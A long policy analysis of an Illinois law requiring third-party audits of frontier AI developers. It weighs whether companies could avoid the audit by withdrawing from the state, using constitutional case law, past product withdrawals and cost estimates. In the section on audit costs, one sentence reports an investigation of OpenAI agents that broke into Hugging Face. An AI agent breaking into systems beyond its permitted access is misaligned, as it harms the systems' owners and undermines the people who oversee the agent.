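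The court blocked Indiana's audits and inspections of those factories to the extent that they enforced the factory rules. It left room for other audits, such as sampling the product. An AI developer could argue that the Illinois audit resembles the factory inspections, because an auditor would examine how staff in San Francisco approve releases, protect model weights and use the company's models internally. The Act does not require testing the model itself, which would be closer to sampling a product. The developer could add that Illinois, like Indiana, requires a company to hire an outside firm for work done in another state.

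Illinois lets each developer write its own safety rules, which is a good reply to Hamilton's concern that states might impose incompatible requirements, with one demanding a double-basin steel sink and another a single porcelain one. A company that has to follow its own framework does not face that danger, and no state forbids independent audits.

*Legato Vapors* also bears on cloud resellers. Indiana's law covered a manufacturer that sold to a distributor in another state if the distributor then resold the liquid to Indiana shops. To stay outside the law, the manufacturer would have needed an "effective, perhaps even foolproof, guarantee" that nobody would resell its product in Indiana. The court held that the manufacturer's sale to the distributor took place wholly outside Indiana and that the state could not regulate it. A developer whose model reached Illinois only through a cloud company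 could make the same argument. The court did not decide whether direct online sales to people in Indiana, the closest parallel to a consumer app, also took place outside the state.

### How much survived the pork case

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court weakened the basis for both decisions. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces, wherever the farm was. Since the state imports almost all of its pork, most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states, and all nine justices rejected that argument. The Court explained that the older decisions that seemed to support the producers had involved laws designed to protect local businesses from competition. The producers had not claimed that California was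 favoring its own farmers.

The Seventh Circuit had relied heavily on those older decisions in both Indiana cases. Chief Judge Virginia Kendall (2025) was the first judge in Illinois to consider the consequences, in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*, a challenge to the state's drug-pricing law. That law penalizes a manufacturer for an excessive price increase even when it sells to a wholesaler in another state, as long as the drug eventually reaches a buyer in Illinois. Kendall refused a trade group's request to block the law while the case continued. She concluded that *Ross* casts doubt on both Seventh Circuit decisions and that the dormant Commerce Clause probably does not forbid a law merely because it regulates sales elsewhere.

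Kendall recognized that the case was "an inverse of *Ross*". California regulated sales inside the state because of what happened on farms outside it, while Illinois regulated sales outside the state because of their effects inside it. Laws like Illinois's are harder to defend, and appeals courts have disagreed about them. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit upheld an order blocking Minnesota's similar drug law. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* contrasts Kendall's ruling with a 2018 decision that struck down Maryland's drug law. The Third Circuit agrees with Kendall that a law is not invalid just because it reaches beyond the state. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Won't Block Connecticut Drug Price Cap*, the Second Circuit has refused to block Connecticut's cap in a case that raised dormant Commerce Clause and other claims. The court ruled only on temporary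 relief, so the challenge continues.

Legal scholars disagree about how much of the extraterritoriality doctrine *Ross* ended. Denning (2023) titled an article on the decision "*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*: Extraterritoriality Is Dead ...". Bradley Joondeph, whose 2024 article Kendall cites, thought the Court had "glided past" the question of what the Constitution forbids when a state legislates beyond its borders.

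The Court left that question open in a footnote about *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a case about an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. The law could have governed an offer to buy a company's shares even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. Four justices, one short of a majority, thought this alone violated the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Ross*, the Court said the takeover law had directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State", and suggested the real objection might instead come from the horizontal separation of powers, the principle that each state's authority ends where another's begins. Kendall left that principle, the Due Process Clause and the *Pike* test for later stages of the drug case, because the trade group had not relied on them in its request.

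The two Indiana decisions may therefore still be right on their facts, even if the general rule behind them no longer holds. Indiana had tried to govern loans made in Illinois and the sinks in other states' factories, and a court could strike down such laws as favoritism, or under the separation of powers, without reviving the old rule. The Seventh Circuit could say so in the trade group's appeal from Kendall's ruling. The docket in Georgetown Law's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* shows that the court was still setting deadlines in July 2026, so the appeal appears to be pending. The court's decision will be the best available guide to how federal judges in Illinois would treat the AI audit.

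### Why the right to leave helps Illinois

The state's own argument in the drug case shows the difficulty with the broad reading of the audit duty. The Illinois Attorney General's *Brief of Defendant-Appellee* (2026) defends the drug law on the ground that it covers only drugs "ultimately sold in Illinois". Every application of the law therefore has a connection to the state, unlike the takeover law in *Edgar*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026) summarizes the business side's reply that the mere possibility of a later resale in Illinois does not let the state control a deal between two companies elsewhere.

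If an AI developer missed its audit but still served customers in Illinois, the Attorney General's office could repeat its argument from the drug case. If the developer had left entirely, the office would have to argue that Illinois may regulate a company with no connection to the state, which its lawyers recently argued the drug law does not do. Courts also tend to choose an interpretation that avoids serious constitutional doubt when the text allows one. Both considerations favor the narrow reading, under which a company can avoid the audit by leaving Illinois.

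A company's freedom not to sell in a state helps make that state's rules valid. The Court in *Ross* started from the principle that companies that choose to sell in several states must normally follow each state's laws. Four justices also noted that pork producers could comply, keep a separate supply for California or withdraw from that market. Hamilton describes an earlier example, a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs containing mercury. Another appeals court upheld it even though some manufacturers might have stopped selling bulbs in Vermont. The Illinois audit resembles these laws if it is a condition of doing business in Illinois, but it looks much more like Indiana's attempt to regulate loans in Illinois if a company must undergo the audit wherever it does business.

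This argument depends on the company having a real choice. Akerman expects challengers to say that the Act dictates conduct nationwide, because a developer cannot divide its models and safety practices by state. The practical point is sound, since OpenAI could not keep a separate safety team for Illinois customers. An audit required because of those customers would examine the team that serves everyone. But OpenAI can still decide not to serve them, much as a pork producer can decide not to sell in California.

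A developer that publishes its weights or lets others resell its models may be unable to keep them out of Illinois, which makes leaving less of a real choice. If a court treated every unintended use in the state as the developer's deployment, it would come close to requiring the foolproof guarantee that troubled the Seventh Circuit. Illinois would be safer accepting a reasonable effort to leave. No court has said how much effort would be enough.

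A developer that stayed in Illinois could still challenge the audit under *Pike*. Three justices in *Ross*, Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, thought that judges could not sensibly weigh the costs and benefits of the pork law. Gorsuch called it "a task no court is equipped to undertake", according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*. The other six did not join that part of the opinion, so *Pike* remains available. Akerman nevertheless expects the Act to survive, because it does not discriminate against other states, covers only the largest developers and aims to prevent mass casualties. An audit would also cost little compared with these companies' revenue, which weakens the claim that the burden is excessive. The risk to trade secrets would be a stronger argument, although the Act lets a developer restrict what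 auditors copy and what the developer itself publishes.

The Illinois Attorney General also warns in the drug case against giving manufacturers "an incentive to avoid physical presence" in Illinois while they still profit from its residents. The warning would apply to an AI company that closed its Chicago office but kept its Illinois customers through a reseller, but not to one that gave up those customers too.

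### Suing a company that has left

Even if the audit duty applied to an absent company, an Illinois court would need jurisdiction (legal power) over that company. A corporation can generally be sued on any claim in the state where it has its headquarters and the state where it is incorporated. In other states, the claim must arise from or relate to the company's dealings with that state. None of the leading AI developers has its headquarters in Illinois.

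Leaving would not protect a company from claims about its time in Illinois. If a company served Illinois customers throughout 2028, never hired an auditor and left the following January, the Attorney General could still sue over the missed audit, because the duty arose while the company was doing business in the state. If the company had left in 2027, its failure to hire an auditor in 2028 would have no obvious connection to anything it had done in Illinois. A departure in mid-2028 would be harder to judge, because the company could argue that it still had until December to hire an auditor.

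The Seventh Circuit considered a similar question in *Illinois v. Hemi Group* (2010). Hemi, a New Mexico company, sold cigarettes online to buyers across the country but refused orders from New York because of litigation there. When Illinois sued over sales to its residents, Hemi argued that it had not aimed its business at Illinois in particular. The court let the case proceed in Illinois, observing that Hemi's refusal of New York orders showed it knew how to avoid being sued in a given state. An AI company that effectively blocked Illinois could use that reasoning in its favor, but the case would help the Attorney General if the company advertised a block and kept accepting Illinois customers.

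A company that closed its Illinois operations might remain registered to do business there. The Supreme Court held in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) that Pennsylvania could treat registration as consent to be sued on any claim. Illinois adopted a similar rule in 2025, but only for lawsuits about exposure to toxic substances, so registration alone would probably not allow a suit over an AI audit.

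Illinois might also struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no money or property in the state. It would have to ask a court in another state, such as California, to enforce its judgment. States must normally enforce one another's judgments, but an old exception covers judgments that punish an offense against the state that issued them. A developer could argue that a civil penalty for missing an audit fits the exception, and Illinois could answer that the penalty is a means of regulation. No court has decided this question for the Illinois Act.

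## What happened when companies withheld products from a state or country?

Companies have withheld products from Illinois before because of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The 2008 law requires a company to give notice and get written consent before it collects data such as a face scan. People can sue for fixed sums if a company takes their data without consent, while the AI law gives individuals no right to sue. Google, Amazon, Meta and Sony have all withheld a product or feature from Illinois residents since BIPA passed. Most of these companies switched off one feature and kept doing business in the state.

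### Features switched off in Illinois

Google's Nest security cameras can learn the faces of people who visit a home and tell the owner who is there. Google's help page *Learn about familiar face detection* lists the feature as unavailable on cameras used in Illinois, although the cameras themselves work there. In 2023, a Google representative said on the company's support forum that Google had disabled the feature "as a precaution" because of state legislation. The block costs Google very little, but it sometimes affects people outside Illinois. The representative was replying to one such customer, Tsiz (2023), and suggested checking the address entered when setting up the camera.

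Google had taken the same approach in January 2018 with a tool that matched users' selfies to famous paintings. Proskauer's *Google App Disables Art-Selfie Biometric Comparison Tool in Illinois and Texas* (2018) notes that people in Washington State could still use it, although that state also had a biometric privacy law. Google evidently responded to the details of each law, and only Illinois's let individuals sue for damages.

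Amazon said in 2025 that it would not offer a similar face-recognition feature for its Ring doorbells in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. The digital rights group EFF took this as a strong sign that the feature could not survive legal scrutiny in Illinois and Texas. That may be right, but a company can also withhold a lawful feature to avoid paying for lawsuits.

In May 2022, Meta turned off face filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas, citing the cost of lawsuits. It said that the filters did not use facial recognition and that neither state's law covered them, but that it wanted to avoid "meritless and distracting litigation", according to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022). Meta had just paid $650 million to settle an Illinois class action over facial recognition. The Texas attorney general had also sued it two months earlier, in a case that he said could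 bring penalties of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022).

Snopes' *Did Texas Ban Instagram Filters?* explains that Meta disabled the filters itself, although some social media users thought Texas had banned them. The filters came back in Texas about a week later with a message that asked users for permission first, according to CBS News' *Instagram filters back in Texas, but users must opt in*. Meta had promised the same opt-in system for Illinois. If that message was enough to deal with the legal risk, the filters were not a good example of a product that the law made impossible.

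Sony withheld a whole product, its robot dog Aibo, from Illinois. When the current model went on sale in the United States in September 2018, Sony (2018) said that it was not for sale or use in Illinois. Trusted Reviews attributed this to the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because Aibo has a camera in its nose and learns to recognize the members of a household. More than five years later, Sony (2024) still excluded Illinois and had added Baltimore, which it identified by a list of postal codes. Illinois residents could use Aibo's phone app, but only without registering a dog.

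Illinois did not repeal BIPA to get any of these products back. In 2024 legislators reduced the damages available under the law, but after a court ruling had exposed employers to enormous claims for scanning workers' fingerprints. Those employers had stayed in Illinois and lobbied for the change.

### Clearview AI gives up its Illinois customers

Clearview AI, a New York startup, had a much bigger problem with BIPA because the law threatened its main product. The company collects photographs from public websites and lets customers search them by face. In January 2020 an Illinois resident, David Mutnick, sued it for using people's faces without consent and later asked for an injunction.

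That May, to avoid the injunction, Clearview told the court it was canceling the accounts of all Illinois-based entities and all non-government accounts anywhere. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition* found that more than 105 Illinois entities had used the service, most of them local police departments. The Chicago police had paid $49,875 for 30 people to use it for two years, so the state was not a large source of revenue.

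Clearview could easily cancel the accounts, but identifying photos of Illinois residents was harder. The company said it would stop collecting photos whose hidden location data pointed to Illinois, photos from servers in the state, and photos from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". But sites like Facebook and Instagram usually remove location data when someone posts a picture, so a photo of a Chicago resident on Instagram would probably have remained in the database. Mutnick's lawyer said the changes left Illinois residents exposed to the same harm.

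The withdrawal did not end Clearview's legal trouble. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued in an Illinois court later that month, and in August 2021 the court refused to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. The parties settled in May 2022. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview accepted:

- a permanent nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its database, unless it complies with BIPA or one of its exemptions applies;
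- a five-year ban on serving state and local agencies, or any private entity, in Illinois;
- a five-year duty to filter out photos that carry Illinois location data;
- a form that lets Illinois residents ask Clearview to block their faces from search results.

The settlement therefore turned much of Clearview's voluntary withdrawal into a legal obligation. The five-year terms expire in May 2027. Federal agencies can still use the service, even in Illinois.

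A separate class action continues, and claims from before Clearview canceled its Illinois accounts remain unsettled more than six years later. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out a settlement that would have given the people in Clearview's database the value of a 23 percent stake in the company. Illinois residents would have received ten times as much as people in most other states. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026) explained that nobody had represented the people due to receive the least.

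### Pornhub leaves more than twenty states

The largest recent withdrawal in the United States involves pornography websites. Since 2023, about half the states have required adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, first complied in Louisiana, where users could prove their age with a state-approved app that scans driver's licenses. Aylo says its traffic there fell by about 80 percent, according to Axios' *Why North Carolinians are emailing state reps about porn* (2024).

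If that figure is right, it explains much of what followed. Suppose a site has 100 visitors in a state and loses 80 by complying. By leaving, it loses only the other 20, and it avoids both the expense of age checks and the risk of a fine for getting them wrong. The figure should be treated with some caution, because Aylo wanted lawmakers to believe that the checks were ruinous. But Aylo reported nearly the same effect in the United Kingdom, where traffic to Pornhub fell by 77 percent after age checks began, according to Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?*

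Aylo blocked its sites in Utah in 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Aylo left Texas in March 2024, after an appeals court allowed the state's age-check requirement to take effect, and told users that the law violated adults' right to see protected speech. Texas could fine a site up to $10,000 a day. By early 2026, Aylo had blocked its sites in more than twenty states, and *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) describes withdrawal as the dominant business response to age-check laws.

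The withdrawals did not stop the laws from spreading. Utah was among the first states to pass one, and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* counts 25 by the time of its analysis. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law, which Easley (2026), in *Screening Speech*, calls a turning point for state regulation of sexual content online. However, many supporters of these laws would be glad to see Pornhub go. Illinois officials have no such wish for ChatGPT or Claude, so a similar departure would put more pressure on them.

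Many users found other ways to watch. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* tracked individuals' browsing and found that the restrictions reduced total time on adult sites by only about 10 percent. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top sites, about 50 remained available on sites that ignored the laws, and about 30 continued through VPNs. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* also found that Google searches for the leading site that followed the laws fell by 51 percent, while searches for its main noncompliant rival rose by 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6 percent.

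In 2026 Utah tried to stop people from using VPNs to avoid age checks by making sites liable for users in the state who disguised their location to do so. Aylo sued, arguing that it would have to locate every user in the world and could be liable for missing one. In September Judge David Barlow temporarily blocked that part of the law, agreeing that it "essentially imposes strict liability" for mistakes about location, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. The ruling gives Illinois a reason not to require an AI company that leaves the state to block every user there. But it is preliminary and concerns access to lawful speech, which an audit requirement does not restrict in the same way.

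Aylo has returned to only one market, the United Kingdom. It complied with British law for six months and then, from February 2, 2026, blocked everyone who had not already verified their age, according to 404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub*. In May it readmitted people using iPhones and iPads. The law had not changed, but Apple had begun checking British users' ages on the device itself, which took over the task that was driving visitors away. 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again* describes this as Aylo's first return to a market it had left over age checks.

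### Ride-hailing, social media and news

Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, over a rule that required fingerprint-based background checks for drivers. Complying would have been fairly cheap for companies of their size, but they said their own checks were good enough and fingerprinting would slow driver recruitment. They spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the rule, lost it on May 7, 2016, and stopped service two days later.

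Smaller ride services accepted the fingerprinting and took over much of the business, and a group of local people set up a nonprofit service, RideAustin. The city kept its rule, but Uber and Lyft, which had failed to persuade Austin's voters or its council, appealed to the Texas legislature. In May 2017 it passed a statewide law that overrode the rule, and both companies returned at once. AI companies that dislike the Illinois audit could similarly ask Congress to override it.

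The social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025. A state law required it to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for minors, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Bluesky said its small team could not build the necessary system and objected to collecting so much personal information. It had agreed to narrower age checks in the United Kingdom. Larger social networks with more money and staff stayed in Mississippi, which suggests that company size mattered as well as the law's content. No company subject to the Illinois audit could plausibly say it was too small to pay for one.

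A large company can withhold part of its service for years, as Meta did with news in Canada. In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which required the biggest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Meta objected to paying for links that publishers posted themselves, and in August it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. The block was still in place more than two years later. Canadians could still use both services for everything else, so Meta kept its users and most of its advertising.

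Google also threatened to remove news links in Canada, but that November it settled with the government and agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year. News is more useful to a search engine than to a social network, which probably explains why Google settled while Meta withdrew news from its platforms.

### Two threats to leave

Google had made a larger threat in Australia. In January 2021 Mel Silva, who ran its Australian business, told a parliamentary committee that Google would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine if a proposed law on payments to publishers passed unchanged. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that Australia did not respond to threats. Microsoft then offered its search engine, Bing, as a replacement and said it was willing to accept the rules.

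Australia's Parliament passed the law in February 2021, after amendments that encouraged platforms to make private deals with publishers and so avoid its strictest provisions. Google made the deals and never withdrew its search engine. Its threat to withdraw was followed by a milder law, but it's difficult to say how much the threat contributed, since Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week during the final negotiations and publishers were also lobbying.

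Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer threat in May 2023, when the European Union was considering strict duties for general-purpose AI models in its AI Act. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI stayed.

Altman's remark came while legislators were still negotiating, when it could influence the law's text with little downside for OpenAI. It also applied only if OpenAI could not comply, so he had promised very little if the company always expected to find a way.

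### What AI companies have withheld

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said the company had no legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, on April 28. By then it had published more information about how it used data, created a form for people to object to that use, and begun asking users to confirm their age.

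These changes cost OpenAI little compared with losing a large European market, and some of them helped it deal with privacy regulators elsewhere. The episode also shows that a developer can quickly shut off a consumer app in one country. But Italy is easier to separate than Illinois, because national borders already divide payment systems, phone numbers and many business contracts, whereas few American companies have a separate contract for their Illinois staff.

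Companies have more often released AI products late in Europe than withdrawn them. Their stated reasons differ:

- Google held back its chatbot Bard from the EU in 2023 while Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and released it there that July.
- Apple said in June 2024 that EU competition rules could force it to weaken users' privacy and security, and kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until the following spring.
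- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release a coming Llama model that could process images in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable.

The companies' stated reasons may be true but incomplete. Apple, for example, was also still finishing its features and translating them into European languages, so some of the delay might have happened under any law. Still, these cases are better evidence than a prediction, because the companies gave up some business for a time. They also show that a company can publish a model's weights and use the license to exclude a region. The license for Meta's next image-processing models excluded people and companies based in the EU. This denied them legal permission to use the models, although Meta could not stop them from obtaining copies.

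These delays all arose from disputes about personal data or competition, not audits. In such disputes, a regulator might order a company to redesign the product or delete what a model had learned, whereas the Illinois audit does not change the model.

### The California predictions

In 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047, which included a yearly audit and was later vetoed, predicted that it would drive AI companies away. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener pointed out that the bill would apply to any covered company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so moving to Texas would not exempt a developer that kept its Californian customers.

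Kwon and Wiener were talking about different kinds of departure. A company can leave a state by moving its offices or by ending sales there, and it can do either without the other. Only ending sales matters much for Illinois, because none of the leading developers has its headquarters there. NetChoice's forecast that Illinois would lose AI development was also about where companies work rather than where they sell.

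Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody could test the prediction about it. SB 53, the weaker law that followed, has been in force since January 2026, and no frontier developer appears to have withdrawn its models from California because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their headquarters there, and OpenAI did so even after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law.

This is useful evidence about requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents, which Illinois also has. It is much weaker evidence about audits, because SB 53 doesn't require any. California is also the hardest state for these companies to leave, since many of their employees and customers are there. A developer that accepts SB 53 in California might not accept a stricter law in a smaller state.

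### Comparing the cases

These cases cannot show how often companies that threaten to leave do so, because they are not a random sample. Journalists report on a famous product that disappears but seldom on a company that complies, which makes withdrawal look more common than it is. Many thousands of Illinois businesses have handled BIPA by asking for consent, and hardly anyone has written about them. The cases also omit threats made in private, including some of the most effective ones. If a company told a governor that it would leave and the governor then dropped the bill, the public might never hear of the threat.

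The cases can still show what made withdrawal easier or harder.

| Case | Main burden of complying | What the company gave up, or would have | Separating local users | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest cameras, Illinois | Consent from people filmed | One feature | Easy, by home address | Amazon withheld a similar feature |
| Pornhub, US states | Loss of about 80% of traffic, by its own account | Its service in over 20 states | Possible, but VPNs defeat it | Many ignored the laws and stayed |
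| Uber and Lyft, Austin | Fingerprinting drivers | One city | Easy, by pickup point | Smaller firms complied |
| Meta, Canada | Payments to publishers | News links only | Easy | Google agreed to pay |
| Google Search, Australia (threat) | Payments to publishers | Search in a whole country | Easy | Microsoft offered to take over |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy notices, objection form, age step | A whole country for four weeks | Fairly easy for the app | Other chatbots remained |

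Companies had the strongest reason to leave when compliance damaged the product itself. Age checks drove away most of Pornhub's visitors, and Clearview could not have asked everyone in its database for consent. Uber and Lyft are the main exception. They could afford fingerprinting but feared that other cities would copy Austin. An AI developer could have the same fear about the Illinois audit, especially now that the Massachusetts Senate has copied its audit clause. But Uber and Lyft's departure did not persuade Austin to drop its requirement, and Pornhub's did not deter other states from requiring age checks.

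Companies were also more willing to give up a minor feature than a main product. Google could drop face recognition from its cameras in Illinois, and Meta could drop news in Canada, and both would keep their customers there. Google would have lost more by withdrawing its search engine from Australia. To avoid the Illinois audit, an AI developer would have to withdraw every frontier model from the state, not just a minor feature.

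How completely a company could withdraw depended on how well it could separate local users from everyone else. Uber only had to refuse rides that started in Austin, while Clearview never found a reliable way to remove the faces of Illinois residents. A frontier developer falls between these cases because it can block its own app, as OpenAI did in Italy, more easily than it can control resellers.

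Competitors affected how much business a company lost by leaving and how well its threat to leave worked. In Austin, smaller services that accepted the rule gained customers from the two that left. In Australia, the government knew from Microsoft's offer that the country would still have a search engine. Pornhub lost visitors to sites that broke the law. A developer that left Illinois would more likely lose customers to competitors that obeyed the Act, since it covers a few very visible companies and Anthropic has publicly endorsed the audit.

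## When is a threat to leave credible, and what does it do to enforcement?

A threat to leave Illinois is credible if the company would be better off carrying it out. Leaving pays only if

A > P + B + N

where each letter stands for a yearly amount:

- A is what the company saves by avoiding the audit;
- P is the profit it loses on customers in Illinois;
- B is the cost of blocking Illinois, including geoblocking and new contracts with resellers;
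- N is the profit it loses on customers elsewhere who switch to a rival because they also need the service in Illinois.

A company that left only Illinois would save less than the full cost of obeying the Illinois Act, because it would still have to write a safety framework. California already requires one and New York will from January. The company would save the auditor's fee and the time its staff spend answering the auditor's questions, and it would avoid some risks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* names two, leaks of sensitive information and reputational damage, and suggests that practices from other industries can reduce both.

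A good audit report also reduces A because it has commercial value. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries. For a developer with many such customers, the audit might earn more than it costs.

### What Anthropic would lose

The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026. Usage data give a rough idea of how much of that comes from Illinois. Anthropic puts the US share of worldwide Claude use at 21.6 percent. The company records where and how people use Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index, and Singulariki, a website that presents the data, puts Illinois at 3.7 percent of US usage, fifth among the states. That is about the state's share of the US population, and Illinois produces just under 4 percent of the country's economic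 output.

If revenue followed usage, Anthropic would earn about $17.3 billion a year in the United States and $640 million in Illinois. The real Illinois figure is probably higher because, as Singulariki's *AI in Illinois* explains, the state data come from a sample of conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans and so leave out companies that build Claude into their own software. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from the United States, Illinois would account for about $1.5 billion.

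Anthropic would also stop paying to serve the customers it gave up, so it would lose less than $640 million. If each dollar of lost sales reduced its profit by 20 cents, P would be about $128 million a year.

Illinois audits have no market price yet. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit could cost from $300,000 for a limited one to several million dollars a year for a very thorough one. Computing can add to the cost. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's six-day investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

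Specialist staff are expensive too. Miles Brundage's auditing institute, AVERI, is seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder. If that money lasted only a year, it would come to about $930,000 a person. At that rate, an audit taking 28 person-weeks, the time METR spent at Anthropic, would cost about $500,000. A wider audit and the developer's own staff time would add to that, so A is plausibly between $1 million and $10 million a year.

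Anthropic would therefore give up about $128 million to save at most $10 million, before counting B or N. Leaving would pay only if Anthropic made less than 1.6 cents of profit on each dollar of Illinois sales. By the same method, OpenAI would give up about $64 million, based on revenue that Fortune (2026) put at more than $40 billion a year in August. This assumes that Illinois accounts for the same share of ChatGPT's business as of Claude's.

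The loss could be smaller if a developer is short of computing power, because chips that served customers in Chicago could serve new customers in Ohio. But even if Anthropic replaced 90% of its lost profit this way, it would lose about $13 million.

National customers could matter more than Illinois ones. A bank with 300 employees in Chicago and 5,000 elsewhere is unlikely to run one AI system in Chicago and another everywhere else. If Anthropic blocked Illinois, the bank might move the whole contract to a rival. Losing customers worth 1 percent of Anthropic's estimated US revenue would cost it about $35 million a year in profit, more than three times the highest estimate of the audit's cost.

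### When leaving would pay

The table applies the same assumptions to other situations. It leaves out the cost of blocking and the loss of national customers, both of which make leaving less attractive.

| Situation | Saved each year | Profit lost each year | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leaves Illinois | $10 million | $128 million | No |
| Illinois and Massachusetts accept the same audit, and Anthropic leaves both | $10 million | $245 million | No |
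| California and New York accept it too, and Anthropic leaves all four | $10 million | $1.4 billion | No |
| Massachusetts requires an audit and three evaluations, and Anthropic leaves Massachusetts | $25 million | $118 million | No |
| An Illinois rule delays one major Anthropic release worldwide by a month each year | $143 million | $128 million | Narrowly |
| A developer with $30 million in US sales leaves Illinois | $500,000 | $220,000 | Yes |

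If several states accept the same audit, a company saves nothing by leaving only one of them. To avoid the audit, it would have to leave them all, and four states in the table (California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts) make up about 40 percent of US Claude use. If each state instead required a different audit, the company would save the cost of one audit with each state it left.

More frequent testing would not cost enough to drive out a company of Anthropic's size. The Massachusetts row is based on an assumed cost of $5 million for each of the evaluations that the state's Senate wants every four months. But a developer with $500 million in revenue, all of it from the United States, would make only about $3.4 million a year in Massachusetts, far less than the $25 million it would save by leaving. Its evaluations might cost less than Anthropic's, but they would have to cost far less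 for staying to make financial sense.

Delay could be the largest cost. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, holding it back everywhere for a month would cost about $133 million in profit, slightly more than the company would make in Illinois in a year. Adding the cost of the audit would make leaving more profitable than staying, but losing even a few national customers would reverse that.

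A developer would have much less reason to leave a state that could block a release only within its borders. Anthropic could keep selling its older models there and release the new one everywhere else, losing about $1 million in profit for each month of delay in a state the size of Illinois. California is a special case because a power to stop training, such as the one in its proposed Assure Act, would affect developers based there even if they sold nothing to Californians.

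Illinois is most likely to lose developers with few customers there. The Act counts revenue from every line of business worldwide, so a large foreign company could be covered even if it sold very little AI in the United States. Leaving might cost it less than an audit, or it might never enter the Illinois market, which would attract less attention than leaving. There may soon be more such companies. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the Act's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though one developer may have several.

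### What happens if rivals stay

Leaving a state costs a company more if its rivals stay. If OpenAI left Illinois, its customers there could switch to Claude or Gemini within a day, and some would not come back if OpenAI returned.

Illinois would be in a much weaker position if every large developer left together. Its residents would lose all the best models, and no developer would lose customers to another. But each company would gain by staying if the others left, and an agreement to leave together would risk an antitrust case. Anthropic's support for the Act makes such an agreement even less likely.

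A short shutdown would be a more believable threat than a permanent one. Shutting down in Illinois for a month would cost Anthropic about $11 million in profit, roughly the highest estimate for the cost of a year's audit. The yearly audit duty would still apply when service resumed, so the shutdown's only purpose would be to make Illinois businesses complain to their legislators.

A company might also accept a loss in Illinois to discourage other states from copying the audit. But Anthropic would lose more by leaving Illinois than by paying for separate $10 million audits in a dozen states. Uber and Lyft took the same gamble when they left Austin, and the city did not drop its rule.

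### Two cheaper ways to avoid scrutiny

A developer can stay in Illinois, skip the audit and pay the penalty. If each missed audit counts as one violation, skipping audits for five years would cost at most $13 million. Five audits at $10 million each would cost $50 million, so breaking the law would save $37 million. At $1 million each, the audits would cost $5 million, and obeying the law would be cheaper. Leaving Illinois for five years would cost Anthropic about $640 million in profit.

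NetChoice came close to describing this choice in its testimony against the bill. It told legislators that developers would have to try to hire auditors who did not exist or risk penalties of up to $3 million, but it didn't list leaving the Illinois market as an option.

Refusing an audit would be embarrassing. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it would probably have to explain its refusal to investors as well as customers. A court might also count violations in a way that raised the total. These risks make open refusal unattractive, especially to a company that sells its models to banks and governments.

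A vague safety framework carries much less risk. The company pays for the audit, keeps its Illinois customers and publishes a report with nothing embarrassing in it, because it made few promises that an auditor could show it broke. If the fictional Lakeshore AI had promised to finish its cyberattack tests "at an appropriate time" instead of ten days before release, its auditors would have had much less to report.

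A vague framework gives a company only limited leeway. The framework must address all ten topics in Section 10, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, regardless of what the company promises in the framework. Nor does a vague framework excuse a false transparency report. However, NetChoice's warning that undefined terms would turn the audit into "theater" does apply to a framework that a company has deliberately left vague.

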